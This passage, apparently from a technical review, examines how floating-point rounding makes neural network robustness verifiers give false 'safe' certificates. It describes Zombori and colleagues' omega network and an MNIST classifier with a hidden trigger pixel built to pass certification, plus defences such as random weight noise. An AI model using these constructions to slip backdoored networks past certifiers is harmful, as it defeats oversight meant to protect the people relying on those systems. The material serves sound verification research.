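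MIPVerify reported all 64 images as robust, but CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses bound propagation and from which α,β-CROWN developed, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the dimmed ones. CROWN's lower bound on the margin is usually some way below the true minimum, so the bound can be negative while the true minimum is still well above zero, and CROWN then gives no proof. This gap acted as an unintended safety buffer here, but its size is not guaranteed, and Jia and Rinard built a network on which it failed.

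### Which claim a success refutes

Each of the 82 pairs shows that the verifier's answer is false for the deployed network, since anyone with the same software and hardware can run $x_1$ and see the wrong class. The search doesn't show whether the answer is also false for the real-number network, because it would report the same success either way. If the exact minimum margin around $x_0$ is $+10^{-8}$, MIPVerify is right about the real-number network, but a binary32 implementation with an error of $10^{-6}$ can still compute a negative margin at $x_1$. If the exact minimum is $-10^{-8}$, MIPVerify is wrong about both networks.

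The verifier's error cannot explain all the results in the table. On CIFAR10, the search succeeded 25 times with the Winograd convolution and 6 times with the other convolution on the same graphics card. The weights, the dimmed images and the verifier's answers were identical, so the difference must come from how the two implementations round.

Computing the margin at $x_1$ in rational arithmetic could settle some of the cases. Weights and pixel values are floating-point numbers, which are exact fractions, and a ReLU network only adds, multiplies and compares with zero. A program can therefore compute the margin without any rounding. A negative margin would prove that the verifier was wrong about the real-number network too, but a positive one would prove little, since some other image in the region might have a negative margin. Jia published the trained weights, verification results, attack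 logs and adversarial images in *realadv*, the study's code repository, so this check would not require a new search.

The refuted verdicts all concern dimmed images. Jin and colleagues raise this as a limitation, because the counterexample lies near the dimmed image but outside the certified region of the original test image. The experiment therefore does not refute the 94.63% figure for MNIST, which counts undimmed test images. The result matters little to a developer who certifies a fixed test set before release. But a system that runs the verifier on each incoming image, and trusts the prediction if the answer is "robust", would accept the dimmed image and have no protection against $x_1$.

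Jin and colleagues also test verifiers near the limit of robustness, but they keep the original test image and adjust the radius. From each MNIST image, they move towards the nearest class boundary in steps of length $10^{-5}$ until the prediction changes. They then ask a verifier to certify the original image at a radius of exactly the Euclidean distance travelled. The correct answer is that the image isn't robust at that radius, because the changed image lies at that distance. On an ordinary classifier with 100 hidden neurons and 96.73% accuracy, they found such a changed image for 9,671 test images, and a MILP verifier that uses Gurobi wrongly certified 1,531 of those test images, or 15.83%. The rate was 60.76% on a classifier whose hidden weights and biases they had forced to be positive.

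These percentages need some caution because Jin and colleagues computed the distance in ordinary floating point in the neural network experiments, so some of the changed images may lie slightly outside the radius. They measured how much this can matter on 45 linear classifiers for pairs of digits. The attack succeeded on up to 23.24% of the images with the ordinary distance, but on at most 0.16% with a guaranteed upper bound on the true distance. An exact certificate should have allowed no violations, but most of the apparent ones depended on rounding in the distance. Jia and Rinard's limits on each pixel largely avoid this problem.

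Away from the edge, the risk to ordinary networks looks small. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that checks whether the margin is larger than the radius times an upper limit on the network's sensitivity. The certifier isn't complete, and it computes in exact fractions, so only the network's own rounding can make it wrong. Murray found counterexamples for binary32 networks trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR10, but only at radii between about $4\cdot10^{-8}$ and $2\cdot10^{-6}$. He then searched at radii the networks' users would care about, between 0.141 and 0.3, with both the test image and the perturbed image restricted to ordinary 8-bit pixel values. For the naturally trained networks, he found no violation around any certified test image.

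His explanation also applies to the dimming attack. To refute a certificate, the rounding errors at the two images must together exceed the slack with which the image passed the check plus any overestimate in the check. Ordinary images pass with ample slack, but dimming removes almost all of it. Because a complete verifier is also designed not to overestimate, even small rounding errors can then be enough to refute the certificate.

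### Verifying a slightly larger radius

If the wrong verdicts occur in borderline cases, a user might try to avoid them by verifying robustness at a radius of 0.1 and claiming it only at 0.09999, or by accepting a "safe" verdict only if the smallest margin exceeds some threshold. Jia and Rinard discuss both ideas and argue that neither provides a guarantee.

Claiming a slightly smaller radius than the one verified helps only if the margin keeps falling as the region grows. Suppose a network has one input $x\ge0$, and class A has the score $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.3-6x)$ while class B has the fixed score $10^{-7}$. At $x=0$ the network chooses A by a wide margin. For every $x\ge0.05$, A's score is exactly 0 and B wins by $10^{-7}$. If a verifier's computed minimum for A's margin over B is too high by $10^{-6}$, it will report the network robust around $x=0$ for radius 0.1, and it will make the same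 mistake for 0.2 or 0.5. Cutting the claim back from 0.1 to 0.09999 does not help, because the wrong predictions begin at half the claimed radius.

Even when the margin falls steadily, the gap may be too small. If the margin falls by 10 for every unit of radius, a gap of $10^{-5}$ adds only $10^{-4}$ of margin, while the random search succeeded from a starting margin as large as $3.2\cdot10^{-4}$. This comparison somewhat overstates the danger, because part of the search's progress may have been a real decrease in the margin rather than rounding error. But to choose a gap, a user has to know the slope and the error, and a "safe" verdict includes neither.

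The right size for the gap also depends on the number format. When Murray ran his networks in 16-bit floating point, the radii at which he found counterexamples rose to between $4\cdot10^{-4}$ and $9\cdot10^{-3}$, and in binary64 they fell to between $10^{-16}$ and $5\cdot10^{-15}$. A gap that is more than large enough for binary32 could therefore be too small for an accelerator that computes with 16 bits.

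Jin and colleagues reach the same conclusion about certified radii computed by formula. For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and bias $b$, the exact radius at $x$ is $|w\cdot x+b|/\lVert w\rVert$. They show that the error in this number grows with the number of features and can reach about $10^3$, so subtracting 0.1 does not make the radius safe. Their extreme case has inputs and a bias of $3.3\cdot10^9$ and weights of $3.3\cdot10^{-9}$, which give a radius above $10^{16}$. An error of a thousand is a tiny fraction of that, so a proportional reduction would have covered this case. On an MNIST image that they print, the certified radius is 333.6087764918925 and the adversarial change has length 333.6087764918924, so subtracting a billionth would have been enough. Subtracting a small amount does remove many of the known violations on ordinary models, but nobody can tell in advance how much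 is enough.

A threshold on the margin would catch the example in which B wins by $10^{-7}$, but the right threshold depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every weight and bias in the last layer by $10^7$ multiplies every margin by $10^7$ and leaves the predictions unchanged, apart from rounding. The errors in the scores grow by about the same factor, so a threshold of $10^{-4}$ that was ample before is then far too small. Scaling the scores down instead would make every image fail the test. Jia and Rinard point out that whoever supplies the network can choose this scale, and can hide an extreme factor by splitting it across several layers that each multiply by 10. They add that numerical trouble can also arise without an attacker. Other researchers had seen MIPVerify return NaN, the floating-point code for an undefined result, on pruned networks, which have had some weights or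 neurons removed to make them smaller.

Using a positive value of MIPVerify's "margin" option as such a threshold would make false guarantees more likely. The option, which defaults to 0, sets the amount by which the target class must beat every other class before an input counts as adversarial. Setting it to $10^{-4}$ makes the verifier ignore counterexamples that win by less than that, so it reports more images as robust. A safe threshold would instead count near misses as counterexamples. A user can do this with the "worst" objective by comparing the result with their own threshold, provided that the comparison uses the solver's proven bound on the gap and not just the best input found so far.

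Even then, the threshold has to cover the solver's errors, and the solver's tolerance is an unreliable guide to their size. Gurobi warns that severe ill conditioning can lead to solutions that violate the constraints by more than the tolerances.

Jia and Rinard conclude that a correct relaxation must be sound for both the verifier and the implementation, and that finding a tight one is "extremely challenging". They suggest directions including exact or conservatively rounded solvers and networks with coarsely quantised values. Murray later derived a bound on implementation error in his own setting. His certifier requires the margin to exceed the usual sensitivity term plus a proven bound on how far the deployed scores can differ from the exact ones anywhere in the region. This bound grows with the values passing through the network, so rescaling the scores or adding large biases increases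 the bound along with the error.

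## Networks built so that the verifier misses their wrong behaviour

In the search on trained networks, the wrong class won only narrowly, by less than a thousandth in the examples that Jia and Rinard print. An attacker who also chooses the weights can cause far larger errors. Zombori and colleagues built a single-input network that MIPVerify reports as safe, although half of the permitted inputs get the other class. On those inputs the margin is −1, the lowest possible when both scores lie between 0 and 1.

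### The omega network

The network takes one number $x$ between 0 and 1 and chooses between two classes. Its neurons compute

$$A=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5),\qquad B=\mathrm{ReLU}(1+\sigma A),\qquad C=\mathrm{ReLU}(\omega B-\omega\cdot 1+1),$$

$$y_1=C,\qquad y_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-2C).$$

The network picks class 1 if $y_1\ge y_2$ and class 2 otherwise. The weight $\omega$ is positive and very large, and $\sigma$ is below −2. In the formula for $C$, the 1 multiplied by $-\omega$ is the output of another neuron, whose input is always zero and whose bias is 1. The last 1 is $C$'s own bias.

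When $x$ is at most 0.5, $B$ equals 1. The two large terms in $C$ then cancel exactly and only the bias remains, so $C$ is 1. Above 0.5, $B$ drops below 1, $\omega B-\omega$ becomes a large negative number, and $C$ is 0. $C$ switches from 1 to 0 over a width of $1/(|\sigma|\omega)$, which is less than $3\cdot10^{-17}$ for $\omega=2^{54}$. Neighbouring binary64 numbers just above 0.5 are about $1.1\cdot10^{-16}$ apart, so no binary64 input falls inside the transition.

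When $\sigma=-3$ and the arithmetic is exact, $x=0.75$ gives $A=0.25$ and $B=1-0.75=0.25$. The input of $C$ is $0.25\,\omega-\omega+1$, which is far below zero, so $C=0$. The scores are $y_1=0$ and $y_2=1$, and the network picks class 2. At $x=0.25$, $A=0$ and $B=1$. The input of $C$ is $\omega-\omega+1=1$, so $y_1=1$ and $y_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-1)=0$, and the network picks class 1.

The next question is whether the network keeps class 2 for every valid input within a distance of 1 from $x=0.75$, which means the whole interval from 0 to 1. The correct answer is no, because every input up to 0.5, such as $x=0.25$, is a counterexample.

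In binary64 with $\omega=2^{54}$, the answer depends on the order of one addition. At $x=0.25$, neuron $C$ has to add $2^{54}$, $-2^{54}$ and 1, and a program can begin with any two of them:

- If it adds the two large numbers first, it gets 0, and adding 1 gives 1.
- If it adds $2^{54}$ and 1 first, the result rounds back to $2^{54}$, and subtracting $2^{54}$ gives 0.
- If it adds $-2^{54}$ and 1 first, the exact result lies halfway between $-2^{54}$ and the next representable number above it. The tie rounds to $-2^{54}$, and adding $2^{54}$ gives 0.

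Absorption removes the 1 in two of the three cases, and the final prediction changes with it.

| | $x=0.75$, exact | $x=0.25$, exact | $x=0.25$, binary64, bias added last | $x=0.25$, binary64, bias added earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $B$ | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input of $C$ | $1-0.75\cdot2^{54}$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $y_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $y_2$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction | class 2 | class 1 | class 1 | class 2 |

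The choice of $2^{54}$ is deliberate. With $\omega=2^{53}$, the third order would give the correct result, because binary64 can represent $2^{53}-1$ exactly. Zombori and colleagues likewise remark that smaller values of $\omega$ "do not guarantee adversariality".

If the verifier also loses the 1, whether in the upper bound of $C$ or at a later step, it treats $C$ as inactive for every $x$. Then $y_1$ is always 0 and $y_2$ is always 1, so class 1 never occurs in its model. Rescaling the constraint would not preserve the 1, because dividing by $2^{54}$ turns the sum into $1-1+2^{-54}$, and $1+2^{-54}$ rounds to 1 in binary64.

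### Why the running network still has both classes

Zombori and colleagues assume that the deployed network multiplies the inputs by the weights, sums the products, and then adds the bias. At $x=0.25$ it computes $2^{54}-2^{54}=0$ and then $0+1=1$. None of these steps needs rounding, so the deployed network picks class 1, as the real-number network does. It would do so even in binary32, which can store $2^{54}$ exactly because it is a power of two.

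The verdict "safe" is therefore false for the real-number network and for a deployed network that adds the bias last. It happens to be true for a program that adds the bias before the two large terms have cancelled, because such a program picks class 2 for every input. An attack on a running system therefore needs the bias to be added last. Zombori and colleagues argue that the network's creator can arrange this, since certification covers the network's structure but not details such as the order of additions. They also conjecture, without proof, that an attacker could similarly exploit any other fixed order, or any fixed rule for choosing the order. Their experiments use only the order with the bias last.

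The attacker cannot control the order of operations inside the verifier but does not need to, because two of the three possible orders lose the 1. A verifier has to avoid both at every step that handles the constraint.

### The tests

Zombori and colleagues tested how reliably the network produces a false verdict. They drew 500 values of $\sigma$ at random between −15 and −2 and combined each with 17 values of $\omega$, the powers of two from $2^{54}$ to $2^{70}$, to make 8,500 networks. They ran MIPVerify on each network with Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK, using the query described above with $x=0.75$ and a radius of 1. All three solvers reported that the search for a counterexample was infeasible for every network, although every network has one.

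The 8,500 networks all gave the same result, but they differ little from one another, since all of them contain the same sum in neuron $C$ and changing $\sigma$ only changes how fast $B$ falls beyond $x=0.5$. The agreement between the three solvers is more informative because they are separate products, though all three received their models from the same version of MIPVerify. The tests used Gurobi 9.0.2, CPLEX 12.10, GLPK 4.64 and MIPVerify 0.2.3, and a later release could handle the sum differently. Zombori and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on other verifiers, some of which gave false verdicts too.

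A person who looked at the weights would notice this network immediately, because trained networks do not contain weights like $2^{54}$ and a neuron whose input is always zero has no obvious purpose. Zombori and colleagues showed that an attacker can make the weights less conspicuous. MIPVerify still gave the false verdict on the disguised networks with all three solvers in every test with $\omega$ above $2^{54}$. When $\omega$ was exactly $2^{54}$, it gave the false verdict with all three solvers in 92.3% to 98.7% of cases, depending on the range of $\sigma$ and the size of the network.

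### A digit classifier with a hidden trigger

On its own, the switch only tells small numbers from large ones, but it becomes dangerous inside a larger network, where it can turn on other behaviour. Zombori and colleagues added it to an MNIST classifier for which Tjeng and colleagues had determined an exact error rate of 4.38% at radius 0.1. The classifier has two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 neurons, and was trained to resist perturbations of that size.

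The trigger is the top left pixel, which is 0 in every MNIST image. If it is larger than 0.05, the switch turns on and the network moves its prediction to the next digit, so that a 3 becomes a 4 and a 9 becomes a 0. Otherwise the switch is off and the network returns the original scores. The switch could cause any other behaviour instead of this shift.

The extended network should fail the robustness test on every image. Brightening one pixel by just over 0.05, well within the radius of 0.1, makes the label wrong on any image that the original classifier labels correctly. Images that the original classifier mislabels already count as errors. The correct adversarial error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies or can be made to misclassify within the radius, is therefore 100%.

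MIPVerify with Gurobi reported 4.38%, the same figure as for the original classifier. It therefore certified 95.62% of the test images as robust, and all of these certificates were false.

Ordinary testing would not have revealed the trigger either. The top left pixel is dark in every test image, so the extended network had the same accuracy as the original, 98.11%. But simple attacks did better than the verifier. Zombori and colleagues ran projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges an image in the direction that most increases the network's error and pulls it back inside the radius. With 40 steps, it found adversarial examples for more than 30% of the images. The gradient of the original classifier happened to favour a brighter top left pixel, so the attack activated the trigger by chance. The Brendel–Bethge attack, which starts from a random point, succeeded on more than 90%, because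 a random image usually has a bright enough pixel in that corner.

These successes confirm that the trigger works when the network runs. They also suggest attacking a network even after a complete verifier has certified it, a precaution that takes little computation. A successful attack refutes the certificate, but a failed one proves little, since with a more complicated trigger pattern both methods dropped back to their success rates on the original classifier, below 3%.

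### Small random changes to the weights

As a defence, Zombori and colleagues propose multiplying every weight and bias $w$ by $1+u$ before verification, where $u$ is a random number between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, drawn separately for each parameter. Here $\varepsilon$ is the noise level for the parameters, not the radius around the input. They recommend $\varepsilon=10^{-9}$ for this attack, so each parameter changes by at most a billionth of its size.

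The switch relies on two large terms that cancel exactly, and the noise destroys that equality. For $x$ below 0.5, the input of $C$ becomes

$$\omega(1+u_1)(1+u_0)-\omega(1+u_2)(1+u_3)+(1+u_4)\;\approx\;1+\omega\,(u_0+u_1-u_2-u_3).$$

The five random numbers belong to the bias of $B$, the two large weights, the bias of the constant neuron and the bias of $C$. With $\omega=2^{54}$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-9}$, $\omega\varepsilon$ is about 18 million, so the leftover from the two large terms is typically millions of times larger than the 1 that used to decide the result.

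If the sum $u_0+u_1-u_2-u_3$ evaluates to $+10^{-9}$, the input of $C$ is about 18 million. Class 1 still wins for $x$ below 0.5, and losing a 1 to rounding no longer matters because the input stays far above zero. The verifier computes a positive upper limit on $C$ in any order of addition and can find the counterexample. If the sum evaluates to $-10^{-9}$, the input of $C$ is about −18 million, so $C$ is 0 for every $x$ and the network always picks class 2.

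The random sum is as likely to be positive as negative, so about half of the draws expose the hidden behaviour and half remove it. The chance of landing in between, with an input of $C$ between 0 and 1, is negligible. When a draw removes the behaviour, the verifier is correct to answer "safe" for the changed network, but the original network still contains the working switch.

Zombori and colleagues conclude that a certifier can repeat the verification with several independent draws. With ten draws, the certifier would miss the behaviour only if all ten switched it off, which has a probability of less than one in a thousand. Alternatively, the certifier can approve the changed network instead of the original and require the user to run that one. It then does not matter whether the draw switched the behaviour off.

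Noise of one part in a billion is enough because it is much larger than the rounding error. A single addition in binary64 can lose at most about one part in $2^{53}$ of the larger number, and $10^{-9}$ is about nine million times that. Any switch of this kind needs a number small enough for absorption to remove, and the noise on the large terms is far larger than such a number.

#### Detection

Zombori and colleagues tested the defence on the small networks, with plain and disguised weights, at noise levels of $10^{-3}$, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-9}$. They kept only the draws in which the switch still worked, and MIPVerify with Gurobi gave the right answer in every case.

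On the digit classifier with the trigger, the result was good but incomplete. For each noise level, they chose one noise draw that left the switch working and verified the resulting network on the test images. A correct verifier would again find an adversarial example for 100% of the images.

| Noise level $\varepsilon$ | Images for which the verifier revealed the trigger |
|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 75.85% |
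| $10^{-6}$ | 91.03% |
| $10^{-9}$ | 98.3% |

Any of these figures would alarm a certifier who expected something close to 4.38%. But a system that relies on the verdict for a single image gets less protection, because even at the best noise level the verifier failed to reveal the trigger for 1.7% of the images.

Zombori and colleagues do not explain why detection gets worse as the noise grows. One plausible reason is that the noise makes the numbers inside the model larger. This network has $\omega=10^{17}$, so a working switch outputs around $10^8$ at a noise level of $10^{-9}$ and around $10^{14}$ at $10^{-3}$, whereas the original switch outputs 1. Later layers multiply that output by further large weights. The solver's constraints for a neuron become less accurate as the limits on the neuron grow, which may have made the solver fail on some of the images. Each percentage also comes from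 a single draw, and a different draw could have given a different figure.

#### Effect on an honest network

The defence barely reduces the accuracy of the original digit classifier, which contains no trick. Zombori and colleagues measured its accuracy under different amounts of noise, averaging over ten changed copies at each level. Accuracy stayed at 98.11% for every noise level up to $10^{-4}$ and was still 97.88% at $10^{-1}$, where each weight can change by a tenth of its size.

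Verified robustness hardly changed either. At noise levels of $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-9}$, MIPVerify gave the same verdict as before on every test image. At $10^{-3}$, the adversarial error was 4.37% instead of 4.38%. These results come from one classifier, and a network with smaller margins around its decision boundaries could react more strongly. But trained networks usually tolerate changes much larger than a billionth. They often run in reduced precision, which alters the weights by much more.

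The classifier with the trigger was more fragile than the original. Its accuracy fell to 97.25% at a noise level of $10^{-3}$ and to 37.44% at $10^{-2}$, although the test images never activate the trigger. The extra layers are probably responsible, because they add 1000 to every class score before further processing, and 1% noise on a bias of 1000 shifts the score by up to 10. The original classifier loses no accuracy at the same noise level, so an inspector could treat this fragility as a warning sign. But the fragility comes from how these extra layers work, not from the switch itself, so a different design might not show it.

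#### Limits of the defence

Adding noise to the weights only helps against false verdicts that depend on an exact relation between weights. The search on trained networks from the previous section does not need such a relation. A slightly changed classifier still has barely robust images, and an attacker who knows the changed weights can search for them in the same way.

The noise level also has to suit the number format. Zombori and colleagues assume that both the network and the solver compute in binary64. In binary32, a relative change of $10^{-9}$ is too small to reach the next representable number, so the changed weights would round back to the original ones. A certifier who approved the changed network and then stored it in binary32 would restore the original network, including its switch. Noise above about $10^{-7}$ avoids this, and the digit classifier could easily tolerate that much.

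In their abstract, Zombori and colleagues describe the defence as protection against "our particular attack" and conjecture that other numerical attacks are possible. They also expect an arms race if developers protect verifiers only against known tricks.

### A network built against CROWN

Jia and Rinard built their own network to target CROWN, the incomplete verifier that had not certified any of their dimmed images. CROWN had been protected there by the slack in its bounds, which comes from the linear limits that replace each unstable ReLU. If a network has no unstable ReLUs, each one is either always active or always inactive in the region, so the network is a linear function there and CROWN's bounds are exact apart from rounding.

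A verifier can also simplify such a network. If a ReLU is always active, it changes nothing, so the verifier can merge its layer with the next one by multiplying the two weight matrices. Verifiers do this to reduce the number of nonlinear steps, and Jia and Rinard describe it as necessary for reasonable speed. The merged layer is equivalent to the two original layers in exact arithmetic but not in floating point, because the verifier rounds the product of the weights, while the running network rounds the values that pass from one layer to the next.

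A two-neuron network shows how a verifier can go wrong. The network takes an input $x$ between 1 and 3 and computes $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.1\,x)$ and $u=\mathrm{ReLU}(10\,h-3)$ in binary64. Class A has the score $u$, and class B has the fixed score $3\cdot10^{-16}$. The first neuron is always active, so a verifier can merge the layers by multiplying their weights. The product $10\cdot0.1$ rounds to exactly 1, so the merged network is $u=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-3)$. This is 0 for every permitted $x$, and the verifier concludes that class B always wins.

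A program that runs the two layers one after the other gets a different result at $x=3$. It computes $0.1\cdot3$ as 0.30000000000000004, multiplies by 10 to get 3.0000000000000004, and subtracts 3. This leaves about $4.4\cdot10^{-16}$, so class A wins. In exact arithmetic, $u$ is about $1.7\cdot10^{-16}$ because the stored weight is slightly larger than 0.1, and this is still below the score of class B. The verifier's value for $u$ is wrong in both cases, but its conclusion is correct for the real-number network and wrong for the program.

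The network by Jia and Rinard is built on the same principle, but is larger. It passes a 13 by 13 pixel image through a convolutional layer and two fully connected layers with 16 neurons each, followed by a single neuron $u$. The two class scores are $u$ and the constant $10^{-7}$. The starting image $x_0$ and the weights are random. Jia and Rinard chose the biases so that every ReLU before $u$ is active throughout the region around $x_0$, while $u$ itself stays at 0. They made the bias of $u$ as large as this allows, so the largest input to $u$ in the region is zero.

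CROWN proved that $u$ is never active and reported the network as robust around $x_0$. The function that feeds $u$ is linear in the region, so its maximum is easy to find. It lies where every pixel has moved by the full radius, up or down according to the sign of its overall coefficient. Jia and Rinard started from that image and ran a random search like the one on the trained networks. They needed rounding errors that lift $u$ from 0 to just above $10^{-7}$, and in binary32 a single rounding of a number between 2 and 4 can introduce an error of that size. The search succeeded on all five PyTorch implementations, compared with 82 of 320 cases on the trained networks.

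The result shows only that the verdict is false for the deployed network. By design, the verdict should be true for the real-number network, provided that Jia and Rinard computed the biases accurately enough. For the omega network, by contrast, a few lines of exact arithmetic refute the verdict. Jia and Rinard describe only one network built with their method and give no success rate over many.

They expect similar constructions to work against complete verifiers, though they did not test any. This is reasonable, since Tjeng and colleagues also designed MIPVerify to exploit neurons that are provably always active or always inactive.

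A score of $10^{-7}$ looks suspicious, but the attacker can hide it by rescaling, as with the margin thresholds in the previous section. Jia and Rinard give the example of multiplying both scores by $10^7$ and clipping them to $[-2, 2]$.

The random weight changes that expose the omega network would have no effect here at the recommended level of $10^{-9}$, because the implementations run in binary32, where the changed weights round back to the original ones. Larger changes would move the maximum of $u$ slightly up or down and might break the construction, but neither paper tests this.

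### What the attackers control

Jia and Rinard assume two attackers. The first, which they use in their search on trained networks, can present any input to a system whose network is fixed. The second can also supply the network's weights and architecture. Jia and Rinard acknowledge that this is a stronger assumption but consider it practical, because a service might use a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted source. They also say that the second attacker has a much easier task.

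Zombori and colleagues consider a similar situation. They expect that standards for AI systems will lead to certification by a designated authority, which may use a verifier. Their attacker submits a network, which may contain a trigger, to that authority to get an unsafe system approved. As the network's creator, this attacker also controls how it runs after certification, including the order in which each neuron adds its inputs.

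That extra power matters less than it seems for the omega network, since adding the bias last is an ordinary way to write a layer. But the attack fails if the certified network runs in a program that adds the bias earlier. Jia and Rinard's attacker has no control over the program, but needs to know which implementation the system uses and searches for a suitable image on that implementation. An image found on one graphics card may not work on another.

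The two constructions also differ in what an attacker can do once the network is in use. Anyone who knows about the trigger in the digit classifier can change a prediction by brightening one pixel, without any search or numerical knowledge. The network built against CROWN would be awkward to use as a backdoor, because it misbehaves only at inputs close to one corner of one region, and there only for particular patterns of rounding error, although this is enough to prove the verdict false.

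A certifier could limit the attacker's control by approving the network only for use with one fixed program. The attacker could then no longer choose a convenient order of operations after verification, but could still design the weights for the fixed order, which is the case that the conjecture by Zombori and colleagues concerns. Fixing the program also does not guarantee that the verifier computes in that order or accounts for every order that could occur. Others have since built networks that react to the precision or order of the computation, and these can mislead even a verifier that analyses the real-number network correctly.

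A developer who trains and verifies a network without outside help only has to worry about an attacker who chooses inputs. Zombori and colleagues note that random training methods and the usual penalties on large weights make trained networks robust to small weight changes. The omega network lacks this robustness because its behaviour depends on two enormous weights being exactly equal, which training is very unlikely to produce by accident. A developer who downloads a finished network and verifies it before use is in the same position as the certification authority, since somebody else chose the weights.

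## Tests across many verifiers

MIPVerify gave false safe verdicts on the omega network with three different solvers. To see how general the failure is, researchers ran other verifiers on queries whose answers they already knew, so they could recognise a false safe verdict without relying on another verifier. Some of the false verdicts came from rounding, while others came from programming errors that would cause them even in exact arithmetic.

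### The omega network on other tools

Zombori and colleagues tried four other complete verifiers on their networks, in which absorption loses the 1 that should remain after two huge weights cancel. They ran each tool's public code without tuning it and changed only what was needed to load the networks. They say the measurements are preliminary and not thorough or systematic.

ReluVal was the only one of the four that gave no false verdict. It computes the limits of each neuron as linear functions of the input, without an optimisation solver, and it found the counterexample in the small network at every setting. It cannot process convolutional layers, so Zombori and colleagues could not try it on the digit classifier with the trigger pixel. They doubt that ReluVal is reliable in general and think someone could probably design an attack for it. It allows for rounding by widening its limits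 by a fixed constant, but a small constant is lost to rounding when added to a number like $2^{54}$.

Neurify, ReluVal's successor, adds linear programs. On the small network, it missed the counterexamples once the radius exceeded about 0.85. Zombori and colleagues also tested it on the digit classifier with the trigger, at radii of 10% and 100% of the pixel range, and it reported "safe" for all 1,000 images. At 100%, the region contains every possible image, so "safe" is wrong for any classifier that assigns more than one class, with or without a trigger. They also saw infinities and NaN values among Neurify's bounds and suspect a fault in the implementation. In floating point, every "greater than" comparison with NaN is false, so a program that looks for a bound above zero can find none. Neurify's result is therefore weak evidence about absorption.

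nnenum represents the reachable values of each layer as sets with linear constraints and solves linear programs over them. It handled the plain omega network correctly at a radius of 0.1. Zombori and colleagues then added a neuron that confines the hidden class to inputs between 0.475 and 0.5, and asked about $x=0.55$ with the same radius. nnenum answered "safe", which is false. They do not explain why the change mattered. One possibility is that the plain network has counterexamples at the edge of the region, where a quick trial of a few points finds them, while the changed network has them only inside. On the digit classifier with the trigger, nnenum answered "safe" for 180 of 980 images and "unknown" for the other 800.

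RefinePoly first propagates bounds with DeepPoly, then builds a MILP for the queries that remain open. It answered "safe" for 33 of the same 980 images and "failed", meaning undecided, for the rest. Zombori and colleagues note that their run on the original classifier came close to RefinePoly's published results but did not match them exactly, so this test may not be entirely accurate, but all 33 certificates are still false.

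nnenum and RefinePoly reported no counterexamples on this classifier, although every image has one. They falsely certified fewer test images than MIPVerify, which certified 95.62%, only because they left most queries undecided.

In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity repeated the attack on more tools. Bánhelyi and Jelasity had also worked on the 2021 study, so this is not an independent replication. The 2025 study used the first 100 MNIST test images, and the original classifier is robust on 97 of them. A tool passed if it certified none of the 100 images on the network with the trigger. An incomplete verifier can pass by leaving every query undecided, so a pass shows only that the tool gave no false guarantee.

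| Tool | Uses a linear or mixed-integer solver | 2021 tests | 2025 retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | yes | false "safe" | false "safe" |
| RefinePoly | yes | false "safe" for 33 of 980 | false "safe" |
| RefineZono | yes | – | solver error |
| Neurify | yes | false "safe" for 1,000 of 1,000 | – |
| nnenum | yes | false "safe" for 180 of 980 | – |
| MN-BaB | no | – | false "safe" |
| β-CROWN, 64-bit | no | – | passed |
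| GCP-CROWN, 64-bit | no | – | passed |
| DeepPoly, DeepZ | no | – | passed |
| ReluVal | no | passed (small network only) | – |

Every tool that relies on a linear or mixed-integer solver gave false guarantees except RefineZono, which stopped with a Gurobi error. RefinePoly runs DeepPoly first and then adds the MILP. DeepPoly alone gave none, so RefinePoly's false guarantees must come from the MILP.

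The retest also helps locate the error in MIPVerify. Szász and colleagues report that MIPVerify's interval arithmetic rounds upper limits up and lower limits down. Rounding up turns $2^{54}+1$ into $2^{54}+4$, so the critical neuron's upper limit stays at 1 or more in any order of addition, instead of falling to 0. If the 2021 version rounded the same way, the interval step did not lose the 1. The remaining possible sources are the linear programs that tighten the limits, the solver's presolve, and the main search.

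Whether a verifier uses a solver predicts most of the results in the table, but not MN-BaB's failure. MN-BaB is a branch-and-bound verifier that runs in PyTorch and improves its bounds by gradient steps. Szász and colleagues explain the results by saying that only verifiers that "use optimization in some form" are vulnerable. That description fits MN-BaB, but it also fits β-CROWN, the bound-propagation method behind α,β-CROWN. β-CROWN adjusts its bounds by gradient steps too, and it passed. The cause of MN-BaB's failure is still unknown.

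DeepPoly and DeepZ passed because they add an error term to each sum. In binary64 the term is $2^{-52}$ times the size of each number, so for $2^{54}$ it is 4, more than enough to cover a lost 1. β-CROWN ignores rounding errors completely, according to Szász and colleagues. It passed because bound propagation in the usual order adds the bias last, which avoids the absorption. A network built for a different order could fool it, and the study's own networks, whose behavior depends on the precision or order of the deployed computation, fooled every tool in the retest.

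### Counterexamples planted by training

The omega network tests for one specific weakness. In *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024), Zhou, Xu and colleagues wanted a general test for false safe verdicts on networks with ordinary weights. They trained small networks to misclassify chosen inputs and resist attacks everywhere else, so a verifier has to reason about the whole region instead of settling the query with a quick search.

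To plant a counterexample, they draw a random input $x_0$ and give it a random label. They then move every coordinate by between 98% and 100% of the radius $\varepsilon$, up or down at random, and assign the resulting point a different label. The planted point therefore lies close to a corner of the permitted region. Training combines two aims:

- At the planted point, the wrong class should lead by about 0.01. The penalty stops there, because a larger lead makes the point easier for attacks to find.
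- Everywhere else in the region, the network should predict the right class. In each round, an attack looks for a misclassified input and the network learns to correct it. Since each correction tends to undo earlier ones, training also reuses the inputs from the last 300 rounds.

After training, Zhou and colleagues attacked each network from 1,000 random starts of 5,000 gradient steps each and with a separate suite of attacks, and kept only the planted points that no attack found. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 networks, up to ten per network. The networks include fully connected, convolutional and transformer designs, and take inputs of only 10 to 75 numbers. The benchmark also includes queries without a planted counterexample, so that developers cannot assume that "safe" is always wrong.

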